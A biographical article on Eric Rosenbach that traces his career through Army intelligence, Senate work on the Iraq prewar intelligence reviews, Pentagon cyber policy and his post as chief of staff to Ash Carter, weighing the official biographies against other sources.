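# Eric Rosenbach: a career in intelligence, cyber policy and security studies

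## Army intelligence, Senate investigations and corporate security before 2011

Eric Rosenbach is an American national-security official and a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's public policy school. He took charge of cyber policy at the Pentagon in 2011, served as chief of staff to Secretary of Defense Ash Carter from 2015 to 2017, and then co-directed the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs with Carter. Before joining the Pentagon, he spent about fifteen years moving between the Army, business, the Senate and Harvard.

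Most public information about those years comes from biographies that Rosenbach's employers issued, and employers copy from one another, as a repeated mistake shows. Good Harbor Consulting (2011), a security consultancy that had just hired him, left the words "Science and" out of the Belfer Center's name, calling it the "Belfer Center for International Affairs". The same mistake appears later in Pentagon biographies and in the White House's *President Obama Announces More Key Administration Posts* (2013). The White House release has the fullest official list of dates for his early career, but it is probably related to the other biographies and so is only a weak check on them.

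### Davidson, Bulgaria and the Army

Rosenbach graduated in 1995 from Davidson College, a liberal arts college in North Carolina, where he majored in political science, according to an alumni notice, Davidson College's *The White House* (2013). He had a scholarship from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which pays for a student's education in return for military service. Before serving, he spent a year in Bulgaria on a grant from Fulbright, the US government's academic exchange program, and studied the privatization of state-owned firms after the end of communist rule.

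The White House says Rosenbach commanded an Army communications intelligence unit from 1996 to 2000, but he can hardly have been in command for that whole period. HuffPost's *Eric Rosenbach and Matan Chorev*, an author biography from his first years at Harvard, describes him as a company commander. A captain normally commands a company, and a new officer starts as a second lieutenant and usually needs about four years to reach captain. The dates more likely cover all of his active service, with the command towards the end.

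Communications intelligence is information gained by intercepting other parties' communications. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) leads this work, and the armed services supply many of the people who do it. A communications intelligence company has roughly a hundred soldiers or more and works in stages. Operators search the radio and telephone traffic within reach and record what looks useful. Linguists transcribe and translate the recordings. Analysts then try to work out who is talking to whom, and from where, which they can often do from call signs, frequencies and the timing of messages even when they cannot understand the content. Their reports go to commanders and other intelligence agencies.

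NATO troops enforced a peace settlement in Bosnia throughout Rosenbach's service, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia and sent a second force into Kosovo. Commanders in such places want to know whether an armed faction is hiding weapons or planning to attack a patrol, and intercepted conversations are one of the few ways to find out early. His Pentagon biography, the Department of Defense's *Eric Rosenbach*, credits his team with "strategic intelligence in direct support of commanders in Bosnia and Kosovo". The phrase is slightly odd, since strategic intelligence usually serves national leaders and tactical intelligence serves troops in the field. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Eric Rosenbach*, a biography for a 2018 hearing, says the team worked closely with the NSA, which may explain the wording. An Army unit with access to national intelligence could pass it down to field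 headquarters. None of the biographies names the unit or any operation it supported.

The unit's award is described just as vaguely. According to the Pentagon, the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the CIA and coordinated the other intelligence agencies, named the unit the top intelligence organization in the US military two years in a row. Half a dozen biographies repeat this almost word for word, but none of them includes the award's name, year or citation, or shows that Rosenbach was in command for both years. Company commands often last less than two years, so he may share the distinction with a predecessor or successor. He also personally received the Meritorious Service Medal, which the armed forces give for noncombat service, and the Knowlton Award, which recognizes contributions to Army intelligence.

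### World Online, Booz Allen Hamilton and Harvard

In 2000 Rosenbach left the Army and became chief security officer of World Online International, an internet service provider based in the Netherlands. Some biographies name the firm as Tiscali, which is also correct, because Tiscali, an Italian provider, agreed to take over World Online in September 2000. Some biographies call the firm the largest internet provider in Europe, and others call it the largest "pan-European" one. The second description is safer, because Deutsche Telekom's T-Online was bigger but had most of its customers in Germany.

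An internet provider's chief security officer protects its routers, its mail and login servers, and its databases of customer and billing records. The job includes detecting break-ins, keeping service running when attackers flood the network with traffic, and dealing with subscribers who use their accounts to attack others. Accounts of Rosenbach's responsibilities differ. The Markle Foundation's *Eric B. Rosenbach* (2010) lists privacy and network operations along with security, which would have made him responsible for keeping the service running as well as secure. A later Pentagon text filed with Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Eric Rosenbach* (2015), describes a narrower job under a different title, chief information security officer. According to that text, he managed an international team that secured the delivery network, and he introduced the firm's first risk management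 strategy. Such a strategy ranks possible losses by size and likelihood so that managers can decide which risks to spend money on and which to accept.

According to Good Harbor's announcement, he also advised clients on cyber security and critical infrastructure "for several years" at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large consulting firm that does much of its business with the US government. The White House gives his rank as associate and dates the work to 2002–2004, which makes "several years" about two. He was studying for a master's degree in public policy at the Kennedy School in the same years and received it in 2004, so the consulting overlapped with his studies for much or all of its length.

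At Harvard, Rosenbach studied under Rand Beers, a foreign-policy adviser to John Kerry, the 2004 Democratic presidential candidate. That autumn he volunteered for three weeks on Kerry's campaign in Pennsylvania, according to *Hagel's synthesis* (2006), a post on the conservative blog Power Line that summarizes reporting by the journalist Byron York. He then went to work for a Republican.

### Two jobs in the Senate

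From 2005 to 2007, Rosenbach was a professional staff member of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. He was also national security adviser to Senator Chuck Hagel of Nebraska, a member of the committee. He studied law at Georgetown University during the same period and graduated in 2007.

Professional staff members do the Intelligence Committee's daily oversight work. They hold security clearances, read classified reporting, question agency officials on the committee's behalf, examine programs and budgets, and draft the committee's reports. A senator's national security adviser works on that senator's votes, speeches and positions, on any subject that comes up. Hagel also sat on the Foreign Relations Committee, so his adviser covered diplomacy and war as well as intelligence. Such an adviser does not normally see everything that the Intelligence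 Committee's staff can.

Rosenbach could hold both jobs because in October 2004 the Senate gave each member of the committee the right to choose one committee employee as his or her designated representative, with access to the committee's records. Power Line's account, in which Hagel hired Rosenbach to fill a committee post, fits this arrangement. It also made him a Republican appointee with a Democratic past. National Review (2006), a conservative magazine, called him "the GOP staffer" and wrote that some Republicans on the committee were not very surprised to learn of his "plainly partisan background". The article's hostility makes it useful as evidence, independent of his employers, that he was on the committee's staff during its most bitter dispute.

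### The review of prewar intelligence on Iraq

That dispute concerned the intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The committee began its review in June 2003, and its first report, in July 2004, examined whether analysts' judgments were reasonable given the evidence they had. The second phase, whose terms the committee revised in February 2004, covered whether those judgments turned out to be true. The senators had already set the inquiry's questions when Rosenbach joined.

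The first large report from his time there was the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006). Half of it covers weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the means of delivering them. The committee compared the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, with what the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led search team, found after the invasion. Nearly every major judgment was wrong. Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program, had no stockpile of chemical weapons, and had never built the mobile biological laboratories described by an informant code-named Curve Ball. The aluminum tubes that most agencies had linked to uranium enrichment were for conventional rockets, as dissenters at the State and Energy Departments had argued.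 The estimate was right that Iraq had missiles exceeding the range the United Nations allowed. Arms Control Today's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* noted that the Survey Group had already reached similar conclusions.

The other half, on Iraq and al-Qa'ida, was more original because earlier inquiries had covered the subject only briefly. There was no single prewar estimate to test, so committee staff had to assemble a baseline from several agencies' papers. They excluded judgments found only in a June 2002 CIA paper, because a senior CIA official had told those writing it to stretch the evidence as far as it would go. They then compared the baseline with captured Iraqi documents and the interrogations of detainees, including Saddam Hussein.

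The CIA had described Iraq and al-Qa'ida as "two independent actors trying to exploit each other". The committee concluded that this description fit Osama bin Laden but not Saddam, who distrusted al-Qa'ida and refused its requests for material help. The committee could confirm only one of the meetings reported in prewar intelligence, held in Sudan in 1995. Bin Laden asked an Iraqi intelligence officer for an office in Iraq, military training and Chinese sea mines, and Saddam turned him down. An al-Qa'ida envoy traveled to Iraq in 1998 and again in 2002, and Saddam declined to see him both times.

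Some of the best-known claims did not hold up under this review. Czech intelligence had reported that Muhammad Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, met an Iraqi officer in Prague on April 9, 2001. The FBI could place Atta in Virginia Beach on April 4 and in Florida on April 11, and its records showed calls from his cell phone to Florida numbers throughout the period. The Iraqi officer told interrogators he had never heard of Atta before the attacks. The claim that Iraq had trained al-Qa'ida members in chemical and biological weapons rested largely on one detainee, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, who later withdrew it and said he had invented stories to get better treatment and avoid torture. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a jihadist leader whom the agencies had identified as an al-Qa'ida affiliate, had been in Baghdad in 2002, but the regime was trying to catch him.

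The committee adopted these conclusions by 14 votes to 1, with only Trent Lott, a Republican, against. The process was more contested than that vote suggests. Republicans held eight of the fifteen seats, so one Republican siding with the Democrats could decide a vote. Hagel did so on three of the five contested amendments. On one of the three he was the only Republican to do so, and his vote removed an American general's 2003 press statement about Salman Pak, an alleged terrorist training site, from the report. He voted with his party to defeat the other two amendments. One would have deleted a CIA passage that repeated al-Libi's claim without qualification. The other would have added a comparison with assessments made before 2002 to the conclusions. Hagel was responsible for these votes, whatever Rosenbach advised.

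Senators then disagreed, in separate statements, about what the report meant. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, and two colleagues accepted the findings in general but objected to the Democrats' argument about the earlier assessments. The three wrote that those assessments had expressed more doubt than the 2002 estimate but were still wrong. Four Republicans, Lott among them, called the second phase a "rear-view mirror investigation pursued for political ends" and thought the committee should have been supervising the new intelligence structure that Congress had created in 2004. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat, told the Senate that the administration's case for war was "fundamentally misleading" (Congressional Record, 2006). Levin (2006), in *Senate Floor Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Phase II Report*, called the findings a "devastating indictment" of the effort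 to tie Saddam to al-Qa'ida. Both men went beyond what their colleagues had jointly agreed. In the 2006 report, the committee compared the agencies' assessments with the facts. It did not publish its comparison of officials' speeches with the intelligence until June 2008, after Rosenbach had left, when Crail reported in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that it had finished the whole review.

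The second report connected with him, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Prewar intelligence assessments about postwar Iraq* (2007), came out in May, after the Democrats had won the Senate and Rockefeller had become chairman. Unlike the first, it reflected well on the agencies. It drew heavily on two January 2003 papers by the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. According to History News Network's *Intelligence studies in 2003 foretold situation in Iraq*, the papers had predicted that toppling Saddam could bring internal violence and strengthen Islamic extremists in the region. *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007) quoted the report's main finding, that analysts had expected building a stable democracy to be "a long, difficult and probably turbulent challenge".

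Rockefeller presented this as proof that the administration had had "plenty of warning". Hagel and Olympia Snowe, another Republican, joined the Democrats in criticizing the administration for ignoring the warning, according to Truthdig's *Senators Shame Bush Over Prewar Intelligence*. Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, thought the report too timid. She argued, in comments quoted by The Nation, that the committee should have said outright that the prewar assessments were generally good and that many of their predictions had come true.

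Biographies of Rosenbach differ in how they describe his role in the investigations. In HuffPost's, the closest in time, he "led and authored" both, and the title of the first appears as *Postwar Findings about Iraq's Links to Terrorism*, without its reference to weapons. The Cyber Security Summit's *Eric Rosenbach*, from his early Pentagon years, describes him as leading "two investigations of prewar intelligence on Iraq". By 2015 the Pentagon had changed this to investigations of intelligence "on Iraqi WMD". The biography for the 2018 hearing, held before the committee he had worked for, omits Iraq and credits him with leading oversight of counterterrorism programs.

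The oldest version is the most specific and probably the most accurate. His assignment was counterterrorism, which matches the al-Qa'ida half of the 2006 report but not the weapons half. The Pentagon's wording looks like a later editor's shorthand for a report with WMD in its title. "Authored" still overstates his role. The report's opening pages list the senators, the two staff directors and the chief clerk, and senators bargained over the conclusions from May 2006 and amended them by vote in August. His claim to have led the 2007 report is harder to judge, because by then he was working for a member of the minority party. He can reasonably be credited with substantial staff work on the terrorism findings and some part in the 2007 report, but the committee made the judgments in both reports.

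### The Belfer Center, Markle and Good Harbor

In 2007 Rosenbach returned to Harvard as executive director for research at the Belfer Center. The center, founded by the biochemist Paul Doty, is the Kennedy School's main base for research and teaching on international security, and it also covers diplomacy, energy and the environment, and science policy. Its fellows include scholars and former officials, and it aims partly to move people and ideas between universities and government. In this mainly managerial post, Rosenbach ran the center's operations, directed research projects on subjects including the Pakistani military, and co-directed a joint project on cyber policy with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He also taught, and in 2008 he advised Barack Obama's presidential campaign.

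Graham Allison, the political scientist who directed the Belfer Center, praised Rosenbach's analytical skill in the center's October 2011 press release, *Rosenbach Tapped for Pentagon Cyber Policy Role*, and added, "I think Eric's strongest point is his ability to make things run." Press releases are not expected to be candid, but this is unusual enough as praise for a university researcher to be informative.

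Rosenbach left in 2010 to become managing director for national security at the Markle Foundation, a New York philanthropy concerned with information technology. After the September 11 attacks, Markle had convened a task force on how agencies could share intelligence while protecting civil liberties, and his job was to get its recommendations put into practice. In May 2011 he moved to Good Harbor to lead its cyber security practice, where he helped companies understand and manage the risk of cyberattack. The firm's chairman was Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser who also taught at the Kennedy School. Rosenbach had been Clarke's assistant as a graduate student. He stayed at the firm about four months, until the Pentagon appointed him in September. By 2015 the Pentagon's biographies of him no longer named the firm and referred only to "a global management consulting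 firm".

### Books on oversight and counterterrorism

Rosenbach's books from these years are closely related to his jobs. He was one of several co-authors of *Defeating the Jihadists* (2004), the report of a task force under Clarke. He and Aki Peritz, a former CIA analyst, wrote *Confrontation or Collaboration?* (2009), a set of briefing papers that explain to legislators and their staff how the intelligence agencies work and what powers Congress has over them.

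*Find, Fix, Finish* (2012), also with Peritz, had a wider audience. The title is a military formula for hunting an individual: find the person, fix the location, and finish by capturing or killing them. Peritz and Rosenbach write that the United States had no coherent counterterrorism policy before September 11, 2001, and that over the next decade it learned to combine intelligence work and military force to pursue particular people, up to the killing of bin Laden in 2011. They say this campaign "devastated" al-Qa'ida.

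The case is strong for the organization that bin Laden led but weaker for the wider movement, because removing a leader does not always destroy the organization he built. In June 2006, while Rosenbach was working for the Senate, American forces killed Zarqawi, whom Saddam's intelligence service had failed to find. Zarqawi's organization survived him, became the Islamic State, and captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014.

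## Pentagon cyber policy and homeland defense, 2011 to 2015

Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta brought Rosenbach into the Pentagon from Good Harbor in September 2011 as deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Rosenbach became an assistant secretary in 2014 and then also took on the role of Principal Cyber Advisor. In these positions he worked on the policies, plans and advice that the secretary of defense used to direct the people who break into foreign networks or defend American ones, but he did not command those people himself.

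### Three offices

A deputy assistant secretary of defense runs one subject area on the Pentagon's policy staff and reports to an assistant secretary. The post does not require Senate confirmation, so Panetta could fill it himself. Nextgov's *Panetta assigns new Pentagon cyber chief* described the job as overseeing the department's cyber policies, strategies and plans. The job was narrower than "cyber chief" suggests, because General Keith Alexander led Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks, and other civilian officials supervised the NSA and the security of the Pentagon's own systems. Rosenbach's office was part of Global Strategic Affairs, where he also served for a time as acting principal deputy, according to the Cyber Security Summit's biography.

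An assistant secretary oversees several such areas and needs the Senate's approval. In December 2013 Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel, for whom Rosenbach had worked in the Senate, reorganized the policy staff. He moved cyber, space and countering weapons of mass destruction from Global Strategic Affairs to the assistant secretary for homeland defense, who lost responsibility for Latin America and Canada. The White House announced that it would nominate Rosenbach for the enlarged post. Castelli (2013) reported in *Homeland Defense Pick* that he would oversee four deputies: one for homeland defense and support to civil authorities, one for keeping the department running in an emergency, one for weapons of mass destruction, and one for both space and cyber, Rosenbach's old job.

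Hagel called this a more comprehensive approach to homeland defense. Rosenbach told senators it offered "many synergies", but he gave few examples. Cyber and space policy had already shared an assistant secretary, so the new part was combining them with disaster relief and domestic counterterrorism.

Rosenbach appeared with five other nominees on February 25, 2014, at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2014). The chairman, Carl Levin, called all six well qualified. The Senate confirmed Rosenbach almost seven months later, on September 18. By then the post was called assistant secretary for homeland defense and global security.

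Congress created the role of Principal Cyber Advisor in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2014. The advisor supervises military cyber activities across the whole department, including policy, money, personnel and technology, whereas an assistant secretary covers many subjects but deals mainly with policy. A small team from different offices helps the advisor, and existing organizations still carry out the decisions.

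The law required the role to go to a Senate-confirmed official from the policy staff, so Rosenbach was ineligible while he was a deputy. But he was already running the department's study of how to set up the role, and senators assumed in their written questions to him that the job he was seeking would include it. He held both posts by March 2015, according to the biography filed with the U.S. House of Representatives. Congress has since created a separate assistant secretary for cyber policy.

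### Homeland defense and homeland security

The best record of Rosenbach's views in these years is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Questions for Eric Rosenbach*, 36 pages of written questions and answers from his confirmation. Staff usually help draft such answers, and nominees rarely depart from administration policy in them, so they are better evidence of the positions he defended than of his private opinions.

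The senators asked him to distinguish homeland defense from homeland security. He answered that homeland defense, which is the Pentagon's responsibility, protects American territory, people and critical infrastructure against external threats and aggression. Homeland security is the job of the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian department, and covers preventing terrorist attacks inside the country, securing borders and airports, and preparing for and recovering from disasters.

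In a disaster such as a hurricane, the military can do much of the work without being in charge. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security, coordinates federal help to the states. If it needs helicopters or engineers, it asks the Pentagon and reimburses the operating costs, but not the troops' regular pay. FEMA had made more such requests since 2003 than all other sources combined.

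This division is harder to apply to computer networks. As Rosenbach described it, Homeland Security leads in protecting against domestic cyber incidents and recovering from them, and it secures the government's unclassified civilian systems. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, investigates the crime and identifies the culprit. The Pentagon defends its own networks and, when the president or secretary directs, defends the country from attack. But an intruder overseas can reach an American company in seconds, and for days nobody may know whether he is a thief, a spy or a soldier. Rosenbach called cybersecurity "a key part of homeland defense" because, he said, many threats come from abroad. That is reasonable, but three departments can still claim responsibility for the same incident.

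Rosenbach's responsibilities extended beyond cyber policy. He named preventing a terrorist attack, especially one with a weapon of mass destruction, as his top priority, and he expected to take over the effort to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. The Ebola epidemic was at its height when he took office, and the Pentagon sent troops to Liberia to build treatment centers and prepared a medical team for cases in the United States. His office was involved because it was responsible for biological threats and for supporting civilian agencies.

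### The NSA and domestic networks

Private companies own most of the networks that run American power stations, banks and telephones. In early 2012 officials and legislators were arguing over which agency should lead in protecting them. The NSA had the most technical skill, but it is a foreign intelligence agency within the Defense Department, and in the 1970s Congress discovered that it had been collecting Americans' telegrams.

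At the RSA Conference, a security industry meeting in San Francisco, Rosenbach said Homeland Security should lead, working with the FBI, and the NSA and the Pentagon should support them, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. He praised the NSA's "amazing resources" but thought it was wrong to have a foreign intelligence agency "doing something that throughout history has been a domestic function", in words that the Belfer Center quoted when it invited him to speak.

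This was close to official policy, though the Belfer Center called it "almost heresy" for a defense official. Homeland Security and Defense officials were already supporting a Senate bill that gave Homeland Security the job, as Nextgov's *Cyber Bill Wouldn't Change NSA Power-Sharing Agreement* (2012) reported. The White House had also just blocked an NSA proposal to make hundreds of companies in critical industries submit their internet traffic to continuous scanning, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in Goldsmith's *White House Shoots Down NSA Efforts to Protect Private Domestic Networks* (2012). Rosenbach was disagreeing with the NSA, but he had the support of the president's staff. By October, Alexander, who led the agency, also favored a civilian lead, according to *U.S. Leaders Cite Partnership as Key to Cybersecurity*.

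Senator John McCain argued the opposing case in a letter to Alexander that March (National Security Archive, 2012). He considered a large cyberattack inevitable and an "existential threat". He wrote that Homeland Security was "already failing in several of its core missions", including aviation security and border control, and that he saw no reason to think it could protect infrastructure better than Cyber Command or the NSA. He also asked whether it could do so at all without the NSA's help.

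That last question was the hardest for Rosenbach's side, since his own plan relied on NSA support. But a civilian department can be in charge and still borrow expertise, as FEMA borrows helicopters, and companies may share information more readily with an agency that does not spy. In October 2012, according to DVIDS's *DOD Seeks Ways to Streamline Information Sharing*, Rosenbach argued that clear roles, with Homeland Security leading at home, would make it easier for departments and companies to work together. The Senate bill failed that year. In 2018 Congress turned Homeland Security's cyber office into a full agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, so the arrangement he favored has largely prevailed.

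### The dual-hat arrangement

The same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA since the command began, an arrangement known as the dual hat. The case for it is that disabling an enemy's computer and collecting intelligence from it both require getting into it and learning how it is set up. The NSA already does this, so a young command can use its people and tools. If the military destroys the computer, the NSA loses the intelligence it was collecting there, and a single leader can quickly decide whether the gain is worth that loss.

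Critics object that one person leading both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command has too much power and an incentive to favor one job over the other. In December 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked thousands of documents about the agency's surveillance, the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies recommended splitting the posts and appointing a civilian to head the NSA. Richard Clarke, who had been Rosenbach's chairman at Good Harbor, was one of the group's five members. President Obama kept the posts combined. His spokeswoman said that separate leaders would need elaborate procedures to coordinate their work.

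Rosenbach told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "at this time" he supported Obama's decision to have one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command, but his other answers were less helpful to the president's case. He said he was "confident" that the NSA would keep supporting Cyber Command under separate leaders, which, if true, would remove one of the main reasons for sharing a leader.

He also expected military and intelligence operations to diverge because they would often have different targets, and he thought it essential for Cyber Command to have its own infrastructure. Spies need sophisticated tools to stay hidden for years, while a military unit may need many cheap, disposable platforms at short notice. If an enemy discovers one of these platforms, the NSA's own access should remain safe because the infrastructure is separate. His answers make a fair case for separating the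 two posts once Cyber Command had matured.

Rosenbach was firmer on another of the group's proposals, to move the Information Assurance Directorate, which protected sensitive government systems, out of the NSA. He preferred to keep it there because people who break into networks and people who defend them learn from each other. The NSA later went further and combined its offensive and defensive organizations. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that current and former officials consider that reorganization a failure. However, a bad merger is weak evidence against keeping both organizations in the same agency.

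By December 2016 Obama had changed his mind and said that Cyber Command had matured enough to need its own leader. But Congress barred a split from the NSA until the Pentagon's leaders could certify that it would not harm Cyber Command's operations. When Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018, no longer subordinate to Strategic Command, it still shared its leader with the NSA.

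Later presidents have kept one officer in charge of both Cyber Command and the NSA. Joe Biden chose General Timothy Haugh for both posts (Demarest, 2023, *Haugh, Biden's pick to lead CYBERCOM and NSA, pushes Ukraine aid*). Donald Trump dismissed Haugh in April 2025, and General Joshua Rudd took over both organizations on March 20, 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). The fiscal 2026 defense act restricts the use of Pentagon money to weaken this arrangement, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*.

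The arrangement that Rosenbach backed "at this time" has lasted at least twelve more years, and other changes are still under discussion. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues* that in June 2026 a Senate committee rejected a proposal for a separate Cyber Force under the Army. Rudd began another reorganization of the NSA in September, and Matishak found its effect on relations with Cyber Command unclear.

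### Presidential Policy Directive 20

Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012 to settle who could approve cyber operations. It was secret until The Guardian published a copy from Snowden in June 2013. The directive distinguished spying on a computer from operations that produce "cyber effects", which disrupt, damage or take control of a computer or something it runs, such as a power grid. Except in emergencies, an effects operation generally needed the president's approval if it was likely to have "significant consequences", such as deaths, serious property damage, retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its economy or foreign policy. Obama also ordered officials to identify foreign targets that the United States might want to attack.

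Some accounts credit Rosenbach with co-writing the directive, and he very probably contributed to it. He ran the Pentagon office responsible for cyber policy. Six months before the directive, he described cyber operations as "a new form of policy tool" for the president and the secretary of defense (Pellerin, 2012, *Cyber Operations Give Leaders New Options, Official Says*). He was then working on how the law of armed conflict applies to these operations, and he was still discussing the subject in public a year later (Lyle, 2013, *Pentagon Official Examines Law in Cyberspace Operations*). The law requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, which is difficult when both use the same networks.

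The evidence supports saying only that Rosenbach contributed to the directive, not that he co-authored it. Presidential directives do not name their drafters, and White House staff normally negotiate the wording with many agencies. Neither Rosenbach's Senate answers nor his 2015 Pentagon biography mentions the directive, although its secrecy could explain that.

Military officers complained that the approval process was too slow, and in 2018 Trump replaced the directive with rules that gave the Pentagon more freedom to act. The Pentagon's cyber operations are now limited more by capacity than by permission. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the forces could supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

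### The Cyber Mission Force and the 2015 strategy

Those forces are mainly the Cyber Mission Force, which the Pentagon was building throughout Rosenbach's time in cyber policy. The plan called for 133 teams and about 6,200 people. Thirteen National Mission Teams would track foreign adversaries and block serious attacks on the United States. Twenty-seven Combat Mission Teams would support regional commanders, for example by disabling an enemy's air defenses. Sixty-eight Cyber Protection Teams would defend the Pentagon's own networks, and 25 support teams would supply analysis and planning. The armed services recruited and equipped the teams, and the NSA trained many of their members.

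In his written answers, Rosenbach described the effort as "still in its infancy". Some national and combat teams were ready to work against threats in the Pacific and the Middle East, but he did not expect the whole force to mature until fiscal 2016. By April 2015 the Pentagon was aiming for 2018. Cyber Command announced in May 2018, about twenty months after the end of fiscal 2016, that every team had reached full operational capability. This meant that the teams had met standards for staffing, training and equipment, but it did not measure how well they would fight.

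Ash Carter, who succeeded Hagel as secretary, published a new cyber strategy in April 2015. He gave the department three missions, which closely match the teams: defend its own networks, defend the country against cyberattacks "of significant consequence", and provide cyber support for military operations. He was also more open about offensive operations than the Pentagon had been in its 2011 strategy. Rosenbach had taken to saying that cyber operates in the space between the traditional tools of foreign policy, according to a panel moderator in a transcript the NSA published. A president could use it when diplomacy seemed too weak and bombing too dangerous.

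Shortly before the strategy came out, Rosenbach told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon's mission to defend the country covered only the most serious attacks, roughly the top 2 percent. Companies and civilian agencies would have to deal with the rest. The strategy's examples of a significant consequence were loss of life, major property damage, and serious harm to foreign policy or the economy, nearly the same list as in Directive 20. Officials would still have to judge each case. According to *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a successor strategy was due in September 2026, with more emphasis on offense and artificial intelligence.

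### The attack on Sony Pictures

One of the hardest cases came in November 2014, five months before Carter's strategy, when hackers erased data on thousands of computers at Sony Pictures, a film studio in California, and published its emails, employee records and unreleased films. They later threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un. According to SecurityWeek, Rosenbach had told an RSA panel while still a deputy assistant secretary that the states able to launch a major attack on the United States lacked the intent, partly because the damage to the world economy would hurt them too. North Korea had much less to lose from economic disruption, and it could do serious harm without bringing down a power grid.

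The response followed the division of labor Rosenbach had described to the Senate. Sony hired a private security firm to investigate and rebuild its systems. The FBI led the government's investigation and publicly blamed North Korea on December 19. Homeland Security circulated technical warnings so other companies could look for the same malware. In January the Treasury sanctioned North Korean officials and organizations. The Pentagon's known contribution was the NSA's technical help identifying the attackers, and the administration never acknowledged a military operation in response.

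It is debatable whether the Sony attack belonged in Rosenbach's top 2 percent. A foreign state had destroyed property and tried to censor an American company, and the Pentagon's strategy later called it one of the most destructive cyberattacks on an American organization. Yet nobody died, the economic damage fell mostly on one firm, and Obama called it vandalism rather than an act of war. The case suggests that crossing that threshold, if the attack did, only made a military response available to the president, who could still choose to rely on law enforcement and the Treasury.

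Obama formalized the civilian division of labor in a directive in July 2016. The FBI would lead the pursuit of the attacker, and Homeland Security would lead efforts to help the victim. Rosenbach had left cyber policy in July 2015 to become Carter's chief of staff.

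## Chief of staff to Secretary Ash Carter, 2015 to 2017

Carter promoted Rosenbach from deputy chief of staff to chief of staff on July 6, 2015, less than five months after becoming secretary. Rosenbach had probably been deputy for only a short time, since he was still testifying on cyber policy that spring. He succeeded Eric Fanning, whom Carter made acting under secretary of the Army.

Carter (2015), in *Statement by Secretary of Defense Ash Carter*, called Rosenbach "the principal architect of DoD's cyber policy" and said he had "the right blend of strategic acumen, technological expertise, and managerial skill". He also described Rosenbach and Fanning as "two of my closest advisors". The statement is Carter's own signed opinion from the time, though secretaries usually praise the people they promote.

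### The secretary's immediate office

The chief of staff to the secretary of defense is the civilian aide who runs the secretary's immediate office and follows up on the secretary's decisions. *Chief of Staff*, the Center for Presidential Transition's general description of the job in cabinet departments, lists managing the people who handle the secretary's schedule, travel, briefings and speeches among the duties. The chief of staff also reviews every document that needs the secretary's signature and deals with the White House and other departments.

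Suppose the policy staff want the secretary to send more trainers to Iraq. They write a memo, and the budget office, the lawyers and the military's Joint Staff comment on it. The chief of staff checks that the memo presents any disagreement fairly, and sends it back if the policy staff have skipped an office with a stake in the decision. He then decides whether the secretary should just read the memo or hold a meeting, and who should attend. Once the secretary has decided, the chief of staff's office sends out instructions with deadlines and follows up with the people responsible, because an office that opposed the decision can often block it by not acting.

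All of the chief of staff's authority comes from the secretary. The post does not require Senate confirmation, and its holder commands nobody. When Fanning took the post, his formal title was special assistant to the secretary and deputy secretary, according to the Department of Defense's *Senior Executive Service Announcements*.

The post of chief of staff to the secretary is easy to confuse with several more senior ones. The deputy secretary, then Robert Work, is the department's second-ranking official and its chief operating officer. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is a general or admiral and the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary. The Army and the Air Force each have a chief of staff, but these are four-star generals who head their services and sit on the Joint Chiefs. The Washington Speakers Bureau, which books Rosenbach's paid talks, credits him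 with "day-to-day management of the largest organization in the world", which is closer to Work's job.

### Policy advice and the handover to Trump

Rosenbach's later biographies describe him as Carter's adviser on the war against the Islamic State, the "rebalance" of American forces and diplomacy towards Asia, and the effort to check Russian aggression. The biography for his 2018 hearing before the Senate Intelligence Committee calls him the secretary's "strategic advisor", while his Harvard Kennedy School faculty page calls him Carter's "closest strategic advisor".

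There is little independent evidence of Rosenbach's part in these policies. He would have seen most of the papers that reached Carter and could give Carter his opinion of them. But the chairman, the under secretary for policy and Deputy Secretary Work were formally responsible for advising on wars and alliances, and much of Rosenbach's contribution was probably making sure that Carter heard from them in time.

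After Donald Trump won the November 2016 election, Carter chose Rosenbach to lead the department's transition team, Defense Daily reported in *Carter Tasks Chief Of Staff Rosenbach To Lead DoD Transition Team*. The Pentagon's spokesman said the team was ready but that Trump's people had not yet contacted it. The task suited a chief of staff, who knows what decisions are pending across the department and can press every office to prepare its briefings.

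### The Defense Innovation Unit

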